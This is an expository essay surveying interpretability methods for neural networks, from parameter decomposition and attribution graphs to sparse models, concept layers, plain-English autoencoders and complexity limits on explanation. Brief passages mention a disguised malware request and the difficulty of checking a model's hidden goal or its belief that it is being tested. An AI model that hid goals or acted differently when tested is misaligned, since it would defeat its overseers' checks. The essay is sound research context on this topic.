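A language model's explanation of its own answer may not match the calculation that produced it, so some researchers start from the calculation. They split a model's parameters into pieces simple enough to name, then look for the few pieces that matter to a particular prediction. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for all four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters. They split about 28 million of those parameters, leaving alone the table that converts tokens to numbers and back, which holds more than half of the total.

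### Pieces and a remainder

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by grids of numbers called *weight matrices*. Suppose one matrix turns the inputs x1 and x2 into the outputs 2·x1 + 2.1·x2 and 4·x1 − 2·x2. The table shows this matrix split into two *parameter subcomponents* and a remainder.

| Piece | First output | Second output | At (1, 1) | At (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponent A | 2·(x1 + x2) | 1·(x1 + x2) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) |
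| Subcomponent B | 0·(x1 − x2) | 3·(x1 − x2) | (0, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Remainder | 0.1·x2 | 0 | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Sum | 2·x1 + 2.1·x2 | 4·x1 − 2·x2 | (4.1, 2) | (−0.1, 6) |

A subcomponent calculates one weighted sum of the inputs and adds a multiple of that sum to each output. A matrix that does only this has *rank one*. A alone gives almost the right output for the input (1, 1), where B contributes nothing, and B alone does the same for (1, −1). All three pieces together give the exact output for every input, but a short explanation of the output for either of these inputs needs only one piece.

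In general, the split of a matrix W looks like this:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each V holds the weights of one sum, the matching U holds the multiples, and Δ is the remainder. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 1,536 numbers to write down.

The exact sum is no evidence that the subcomponents are the right ones, because Δ is defined as whatever they miss, so even random subcomponents would add up to W once Δ is included. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add three conditions: the model should need as few subcomponents as possible on any one input, each subcomponent should do as little as possible, and switching off Δ and the subcomponents the model doesn't need should leave the output unchanged.

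### Deciding which pieces the model needs

A second neural network, the *causal importance function*, takes the model's internal values on a text and gives every subcomponent a number between 0 and 1 at every token. A 0 means one could switch the subcomponent off, fully or partly, without affecting the output, and a 1 means it has to stay on. Training penalises high numbers, so the function should mark a subcomponent as important only if the output depends on it.

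Bushnaq and colleagues require that switching off the unimportant pieces, fully or partially and in every combination, preserves the output. Testing only with all of them switched off at once could miss pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, switching off both changes nothing, although the model uses both and switching off either one alone changes the output by 5.

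Nobody can try every combination, so researchers choose combinations in two ways. In *stochastic* ablation, they multiply each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 0.3 might run at 40% or 90% of its normal strength. In *adversarial* ablation, they use gradients to search for the combination that disrupts the output most. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function until the model's output changes little under both kinds of ablation.

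Without this requirement, a decomposition could reproduce every output in the training data while containing nothing about how the model works. It could have a separate piece for every training text, each giving the right output for that text when all the other pieces are off, plus one more piece that makes them all sum to the model's parameters. The requirement rules this out because pieces meant for other texts may stay on, and they would interfere with the output.

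In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested an earlier version of the method, which used only random ablation, on toy models. It recovered the mechanisms they already knew the models contained. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then tried it on GPT-2-small, a real language model, but for just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 subcomponents in use. Suppressing one or two of these made the model much less likely to name the right sport. After the golf edit, the model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when the prompt asked for golf's most famous athlete. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, the spare subcomponents can learn a shorter calculation that the original model never performed.

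### Exact when whole, readable only when cut

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 of these ended up in use, and the importance function marked an average of 205 as needed at each token. Many have a recognisable role. One activates on the word "it", another on forms of "to be", and a third on coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

The table shows how well different selections of pieces predict the next token. The *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

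| What is left on | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8% |

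With the remainder included, the sum is the original model and the loss is 2.71. So the full set of pieces describes the model exactly, but cutting it down to what a person might read leaves a fairly poor description. In the third row, leaving the "unimportant" pieces on at random strengths works better than removing them, so together they must still contribute something.

The last small improvements in loss take most of the training, so a recovery of 8% to 12% is better than it sounds. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They concede that the figure may not be comparable between models.

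The adversarial results are worse. KL divergence measures how far the predictions moved from the original model's, with 0 meaning they are identical. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So weakening only "unimportant" pieces can destroy the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations someone might realistically perform. They don't want perfect robustness, because a determined search can exploit faint interference between pieces that play almost no part in normal use. Their standard is sensible for someone who wants to edit the model, but it makes whether a piece counts as important depend on how hard anyone has searched for damaging ablations. They also say the current decomposition is less robust than they would like.

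Cutting the weights into pieces doesn't make the description short. The model handles up to 512 tokens at a time, and with 205 pieces at each position, the description of one full text has 104,960 entries. Only 9,972 different pieces are in use, but each consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. Together they contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they came from. If the names given to the pieces are right, the method does save the reader from following all the numbers on every input.

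The subcomponents' names come from another language model, which is given the texts on which each subcomponent is active. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this model sometimes missed the pattern, for example when a subcomponent responds to the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are. To test how coherent the patterns were, they gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents did about as well as the features of a rival method, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

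And this is a tiny model. Mistral Large 4 has about 15,000 times as many parameters.

### Six pieces or 150

Cutting a description further can make it less robust, as one prediction shows. In the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces behind this prediction. They got six pieces when "her" only had to stay probable with all other pieces off, and 150 when it also had to stay probable under random and adversarial ablation of the others.

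| What happens to the other pieces | "her" with six pieces | "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Random strengths | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial strengths | below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six pieces can be read as a simple explanation in which four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. Two results partly support this explanation. Switching off the last piece of the first path in the full model changes the top prediction to "his", and the same six pieces still produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

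But the six pieces alone give "her" a much higher probability than the model's 58.6%, so the missing pieces must include many that favour other words. The six pieces do matter, but it would be wrong to conclude that the others don't. The set of 150 also gives too high a probability, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that it still doesn't capture the whole calculation. They didn't try to understand all 150.

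They think that the same flaw affects much of the earlier research on *circuits*, the parts of a network that perform a particular task, because researchers usually find circuits by switching off everything else in one fixed way. A small circuit that does the task better than the full model should raise suspicion.

Understanding a subcomponent can also make it possible to edit the model by hand. One subcomponent is active where the model is about to finish an emoticon, such as after a colon. The researchers rewrote it so that the model would put an "o" there. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this example because it involved so few subcomponents.

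### Attribution graphs of a substitute model

*Attribution graphs* describe the values that pass through a network instead of its parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of up to 30 million *features*, to match the original layers' outputs with only a few features active at a time. Many of the features matched recognisable concepts.

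On prompts that the 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence, the largest substitute predicted the same next token half the time. Its error in reconstructing the layers' outputs was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

To explain one prompt, the researchers make the substitute's output match the original model's exactly on that prompt. They calculate the substitute's error at each layer and token and add it back as *error nodes*, which are unnamed and whose origins are unexplained. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model calculated.

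Like the remainder in a parameter decomposition, the error nodes make the sum exact without explaining anything further. But the remainder is the same for every text, and adding it back restores the original model, whereas error nodes differ from prompt to prompt, and a substitute that matches the model on one prompt may respond differently when the prompt changes. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

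The graph has an arrow wherever one feature raised or lowered another's activation. In one example, the model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and had to complete the acronym. It correctly wrote "DAG". The graph had three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features for writing that word's first letter.

A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers cut it down. They score a graph by how much of the input to its most influential nodes comes from features it still shows, counting everything they cut as error. For a different acronym, the results were:

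| Nodes kept | Share accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This measures part of the curve between interpretability and accuracy that Gilpin and colleagues asked for, although the score concerns the substitute, not the model itself. The score is also generous compared with a stricter one that counts only influence traceable to the prompt without reaching an error node. For another example graph, the first score was 0.80 and the stricter one 0.61.

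The graph describes a substitute, so its arrows are hypotheses about the real model, which researchers can test by changing a feature in the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and the graph contained a "Texas" feature leading to that answer. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been the wrong name for the feature, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer. Across the graphs, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.

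Some graphs leave out important parts of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that the model wrote "B" because of a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model had found that option, because this happened in the attention patterns, which the graph left out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

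The same approach works for image generators, where the graphs are even larger. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1. The contributions again add up exactly before the graph is cut, because the errors are added back. A typical graph started with about 10,000 nodes to explain only one internal feature at one position and one generation step. Merging positions left 900 to 1,000 nodes, with at least 270,000 arrows between them. Further cuts removed about nine tenths of the arrows and raised the average error by about 4 percentage points.

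### Why a graph of influences isn't the calculation

Bushnaq and colleagues have two objections to explaining a model through a substitute. The first is that the substitute has a different architecture, with far wider layers, so it can perform calculations that the original can't. Ameisen and colleagues give an example. In a graph from a more conventional substitute, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other in a long chain across the layers. Their own substitute compressed the chain into a single step. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does have the chain. Subcomponents avoid this problem because every combination of them is a possible setting of the original model's weights.

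The second objection applies even if the substitute is perfect. An attribution graph shows how strongly one thing influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. As with Integrated Gradients, two arrows with values of 1/2 could lead to an output that averages its two inputs or to one that multiplies them, so nobody can recompute the output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that explaining an attribution graph isn't the same as explaining the calculation.

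They accept that this applies to their own work. Their diagram of the princess example is also an attribution graph, with subcomponents as its nodes. It uses gradients, which underestimate influence where a function has levelled off. The subcomponents do perform the arithmetic within each matrix, but nobody has yet described in readable terms what happens between the matrices, where nonlinear functions like ReLU combine the contributions of many subcomponents.

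Comparisons of the two methods have not settled which is better. With standard training, subcomponents balanced accuracy and number of active pieces better than the substitute's features did on the 67-million-parameter model. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objectives, although the subcomponents performed better under conditions they hadn't been trained for.

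### Training a model to be readable

One can train a new model whose parameters are easier to interpret instead of analyzing a finished one. The explanation then describes the new model rather than the original.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survived, so each unit had only a few connections to follow. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

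One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because more tokens dilute the average. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on these lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the description than a tidy diagram, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

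The objection to switching everything else off in one fixed way still applies to these circuits. Gao and colleagues agree that their test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness. They also checked that removing only the circuit ruins the model's performance on the task. This check rules out circuits the model doesn't use, but not circuits with missing parts.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took about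 a day of a researcher's work.

They also tried to explain an ordinary model with a sparse one by training the two together with *bridges* that translate between their internal values. Changing the "quote type" unit in the sparse model and translating that change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A second example worked less well, and they call the results preliminary.

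*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers each have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models. This is about as close as anyone has come to making the exact description readable, though only for small models.

### Models that split up their own output

*B-cos networks*, which Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced for images in 2022, make a saliency map part of the calculation. An ordinary unit calculates the weighted sum w·x of its input x. A B-cos unit, with weights w of length 1, multiplies this sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between w and x:

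|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x)

If B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3, the cosine is 3/5 and the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. Applying the adjusted weights (0.6, 0) to x gives the same result, so on this input the unit computes a weighted sum. The same is true of units stacked in layers, because multiplying out their adjusted weights gives one set of weights for the whole network. Unlike the local linear form of a ReLU network, this one has no constant term, so a map of each pixel's value times its weight adds up exactly to the output score.

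A unit's output is largest when its weights point in the same direction as its input. Training therefore tends to make the weights resemble the patterns they respond to, and the maps are much less speckled than ordinary gradient maps. The reported accuracy was similar to that of standard classifiers. But because the adjusted weights are different for every input, a map that summarises the calculation exactly for one photograph gives little information about others, as with other saliency maps.

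In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) split the output into concepts instead of pixels. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and must pass its final internal values through a layer that writes them as a sum of concepts plus a remainder the concepts don't cover. Each output score is therefore also a sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. If "medicine" has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to the score for "dose", it contributes 3. If everything else contributes 1, the score is 4.

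The split is exact but covers only the last step. The rest of the model computes the strength of "medicine", and it has billions of parameters and is no easier to read than usual. BagNet's heatmaps had the same limitation. The concept names are also only as good as the labels the model learned from, and the part that no concept covers has no name. The design does make it easy to test a concept, since one can turn it up or down and see what the model writes.

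The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, a share that would shrink in larger models. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models. Those models were each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer at many sizes. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, they found a small disadvantage that stayed constant, while their measures of interpretability improved. The disadvantage is far smaller than with weight sparsity, but the concept layer also explains much less of the calculation.

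### Descriptions in plain English

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a model's internal state in sentences rather than graphs or lists. They consist of two adapted copies of the model. The first turns the internal values at one token and one layer into a few short fragments of English, and the second reconstructs the values from the English alone. Training rewards the first copy when the second reconstructs the values well. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the values.

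*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the state, not that the description is true. Suppose a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may be able to reconstruct the state from the first half of that description alone. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false claim about the state's purpose, would lower the score little or not at all.

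Anthropic's own tests fit this argument. Removing individual true claims about the text from the descriptions increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones did. But false claims close to the subject of the text helped more than unrelated ones, so the score seems to depend on closeness to the subject rather than truth. The rate of invented details also didn't fall during training.

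Supporters can cite experiments in which the descriptions were clearly related to the model's behaviour. In one, the description at the end of a line of verse mentioned an intention to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed the model's internal values from both versions of the description, and pushed the actual values in the direction of the difference between the two reconstructions. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that the push, not the reconstruction, tested the claim. A successful push also shows only that the state affects the output, and it would have worked just as well if the state were a copied instruction rather than an intention.

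The descriptions have led to discoveries. In one case, they suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers traced this to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. The researchers could do this here because they could inspect the training data. Confirmation is much harder when the description concerns a hidden goal, or the model's belief that someone is testing it, because nobody has an independent record of either.

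## How much accuracy an interpretable description must give up

When researchers cut a language model's parameter subcomponents down to a readable number, its predictions got worse. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when a second, simpler model is used to explain a *black box*, a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owners keep secret. If the simpler model gave the same output as the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If people still need the black box, the simpler model must differ from it somewhere, so Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong".

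Rudin argues that an explanation can agree with the model most of the time and still be unreliable. One that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know which cases are wrong can't rely on it for any of them.

Even a description that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a secret program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Criminal history and age correlate with race in Rudin's datasets, so a rule that uses race could predict such a program's outputs fairly well even if the program never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

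Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. According to *Interpretable machine learning*, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

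This policy doesn't depend on the claim that explanations must be wrong. If a readable model predicts equally well, there is a good case for using it even if the black box comes with excellent explanations. If no such model exists, people still have to explain the black box as well as they can. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) supports a moderate version of Rudin's conclusion for medicine. He doubts that very simple models are feasible in that field and prefers neural networks with some interpretable parts, such as a network that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Language models still lose a lot of efficiency when they are made readable, as OpenAI's weight-sparse models showed.

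### Exact about less

Rudin's argument applies to a second model that has to cover every input. A description that covers only some inputs can be exact. For example, suppose the inputs to the two-input network that adds its inputs and caps the total at 1 are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. "The output is 1" is right for 87.5% of inputs and wrong for the rest. "The output is 1 if the inputs add up to at least 1" is never wrong, but it doesn't cover the other 12.5%. A reader who knows where a description applies doesn't face Rudin's problem of not knowing which 10% of explanations are wrong.

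The description "the network adds its inputs and caps the total at 1" is exact for every input and easy to follow. Rudin allows for this case, but would say the network was already interpretable.

An answer to a single question can also be exact. If a bank reruns its model with the applicant's income raised by €2,000 and the output is still a refusal, the bank can report this in one true, understandable sentence. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended this approach. The applicant won't learn how the model weighs income in general, but may not need to know that.

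### When a false description still explains

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that explanations like LIME's misdescribe the model but denies that this makes them useless. LIME's weighted sum computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs, so critics conclude that it probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher replies that scientists often gain understanding from *idealisations*, the philosophers' term for models with these two faults.

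His main example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature but ignores interactions between its molecules. In a thin, warm gas, these interactions have almost no effect on the pressure. Leaving them out simplifies the law and shows that they hardly matter. LIME similarly gives unimportant features a weight of zero. It also covers only inputs close to the actual one, which suits a loan applicant who could earn slightly more but couldn't change everything about their finances.

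A convenient falsehood can also mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law, which leaves out interactions between molecules, with a model of nitrogen pollution that a Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This distance mattered to the question people were asking, because it put too much of the blame on farms. Physicists can verify that the gas law's omission is harmless for a thin gas by adding terms for the interactions and seeing how little the result changes. Sullivan applies one influential theory of idealisation, which permits distorting only what makes no difference to the result, and finds that the leading feature importance and counterfactual methods often fail by that standard.

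Fleisher's argument shows that a false explanation can provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular heatmap does. He concedes that current methods often disagree with one another. Someone who uses LIME can test its explanation by changing the features that LIME gave zero weight and seeing whether the model's output stays the same.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends idealised explanations for the narrower purpose of judging whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded its members, not the state of their brains. He argues that a similarly brief explanation of a model's decision is often good enough if it lets people predict the model's outputs much better than chance, even if it doesn't describe what happens inside the model.

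COMPAS shows that this standard can be too low. A rule that uses race might predict the scores of a program that doesn't, and whether a decision was lawful may depend on whether the program used race. One can tell the rule and the program apart by comparing defendants of different races who have the same age and criminal record. The rule predicts different scores for them, but the program gives them the same score. So an explanation has to predict the model's behaviour on inputs where rival explanations disagree, not just on ordinary ones. Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a tool that scores prisoners, but less obviously so for current language models.

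Even an accurate explanation describes only the model. Grote cites a study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders, so a correct explanation of them would contain nothing about the disease. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses about the world, which scientists need outside evidence to confirm.

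### The shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a precise version of the claim that explanations must be wrong. Let f be the function that a model computes. Its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right output f(x) for every input x. An explanation is another function, g, with its own shortest program. Rao's *complexity gap theorem* states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), the two functions give different outputs on at least one input. The proof is short:

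1. Suppose that g and f gave the same output on every input.
2. The shortest program for g would then also compute f.
3. That program has length K(g), so K(f) could be no larger than K(g).
4. But K(g) is smaller than K(f), so g and f must differ on some input.

(Rao requires K(g) to be smaller by at least a certain constant, which allows for differences between programming languages. The proof doesn't need the constant if both programs use the same language.)

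The theorem is almost true by definition, since K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. It also doesn't show how many inputs the two functions disagree on, or which ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 for one randomly chosen 1,000-digit number and 0 for every other number. A program for this model has to contain that number, which takes about 3,300 bits. The description "the output is always 0" is far shorter and is wrong for only one input, which nobody is likely to try.

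A model whose answers follow no pattern, such as a long table of random yes-or-no answers, is at the other extreme. For most such tables, a description that gets 90% of the answers right must be at least 53% as long as the table, because there are too few shorter descriptions to come that close to most of them. This is a standard result in the theory of lossy compression, which Rao also draws on. Trained networks lie between these extremes. They have learned patterns, so a short description can do much better than it would for a random table, but we can't calculate how much better from the theorem.

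The shortest program that computes the same function as a network may also be much shorter than the network's list of parameters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, each with 8,320 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers. A few pages of code could generate the training examples, train one of these networks from a given random seed and then run it. If the computer did its additions in the same order each time, this program would compute exactly the same function as the network, including its mistakes. The program would be a short, exact description of the network, but nobody could learn from it how the network finds the largest number.

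Program length is a poor measure of readability. An encryption program can be short and still have output that nobody can predict by reading it, while a telephone directory is long but easy to use. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: how many things an explanation refers to, how long it is, and how long the shortest program that generates it is. They note that different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

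Descriptions of a small region can be much simpler than descriptions of the whole model. Suppose a model's input variables each lie between 0 and 1, its output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Within 0.1 of a given input, one number is enough, the output at that input. To cover all inputs in the same way, Rao divides them into a grid and gives one number per cell. This takes 64 cells with two input variables and about a trillion with ten.

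Some functions can be described without the grid. A weighted sum of ten inputs, for example, takes 11 numbers. Rao's proof that local descriptions stay short works only for small neighbourhoods, not for neighbourhoods of any size as Rao claims, because it leaves out the space needed to store a value for each cell.

Rao argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. At most, this applies to rules that require one explanation to cover everything a model does. Rao's theorem doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of a single decision, such as the explanation the Austrian phone customer wanted.

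### The cost of a guarantee

Short, exact explanations can exist and still be very hard to find. Suppose a bank makes five yes-or-no checks and approves a loan if at least three are positive. If an applicant passes the first four, any three of those passes guarantee approval, whatever the other two results are. Researchers call such a set of features a *sufficient reason*. Unlike a saliency map, it guarantees the same prediction for every other input that shares those feature values, and a person can read it in seconds if the set is small.

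Finding the smallest set of features by brute force quickly becomes impractical. Confirming that 10 out of 30 yes-or-no features are enough can require running the model on every combination of the other 20, or about a million runs. There are about 30 million ways to choose the 10 features, so checking them all could take about 30 trillion runs.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that linear models don't need this search. One method ranks the features by how much changing each could push the score towards the opposite decision, then fixes the highest-ranked ones until the rest can't reverse the decision. For decision trees, finding the shortest guaranteed reason for an output is *NP-hard*, so no method is fast on every tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Finding that reason can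 therefore be infeasible even though a person can easily follow the tree from top to bottom.

For neural networks, the problem belongs to a class that most researchers think is even harder. One can check a proposed set quickly for a decision tree, but checking one for a network may require ruling out a huge number of combinations.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that finding the smallest set of features that settles a classifier's output remains hard even if the set only has to settle it with a certain probability. Even finding a set reasonably close to the smallest is hard in general. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for neural networks, the smallest set for one input is harder to find than the smallest set that works for all inputs, even though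 the local description may be simpler to read.

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. One can also settle for a set that may not be the smallest but that loses the guarantee if any feature is removed. One can find such a set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, keeping it only if the guarantee would fail without it. This takes one check per feature, although each check can still be slow for a network.

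For photographs, the guarantee itself may be too strict, because it has to hold whatever values the remaining pixels take, including values that depict a second animal. The smallest sufficient set for "greyhound" could then be most of the photograph, which is too large to be a useful explanation.

### Measuring the tradeoff with proofs

Gilpin and colleagues asked for a curve relating interpretability to accuracy, and the networks that output the largest of four numbers provide an unusually precise one. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, using lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

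Each network is a transformer with a single attention step, and the researchers worked out how it operates. The attention on a number grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in the number, and the network copies the numbers it attends to. If the list is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined, so the network outputs 50.

The description "It attends most to the largest number and copies it" is easy to understand, and it correctly predicts what an average network does on 99.92% of lists. But nobody can be certain of that figure without trying every list, so Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the networks to prove a *lower bound*, an accuracy that a network is guaranteed to reach. The proof has to assume the worst case for everything the description leaves out, and a list counts as an error unless the proof shows that the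 network gets it right. They tried 102 ways of constructing such a proof and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |
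| Sub-cubic, without one averaging step | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 34.9% |

The third column shows how many numbers someone would still have to find by observation if all the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were true. The first proof uses no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. Because of this, a network that gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers, must also get the lists that mix them right. The number of cases then scales with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power. But if the network fails on any of the simpler lists that make up a mixed list, the proof cannot cover the mixed list, even if the network gets it right.

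The sub-cubic proofs save more work by examining parts of the network separately and taking the worst case for each. Suppose the right answer's lead over the others is the sum of two parts. The first part is 0 if the last number in the list is small and 10 if it is large. The second part is within 1 of 10 if the last number is small and within 1 of 0 if it is large. The lead is therefore always at least 9, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1 and can't show that the right answer wins, because it combines a small last number in the first part with a large one in the second. The last two rows of the table show how much a better understanding can help without making the proof noticeably longer.

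If researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on the last number, they can move its average into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and what remains of the second is never below −1, so the lead is provably at least 9. A similar step raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. In another pair of proofs, each with about 2 million operations, a tighter limit on the leftover error raised the proved accuracy from 0.0003% to 63.3%.

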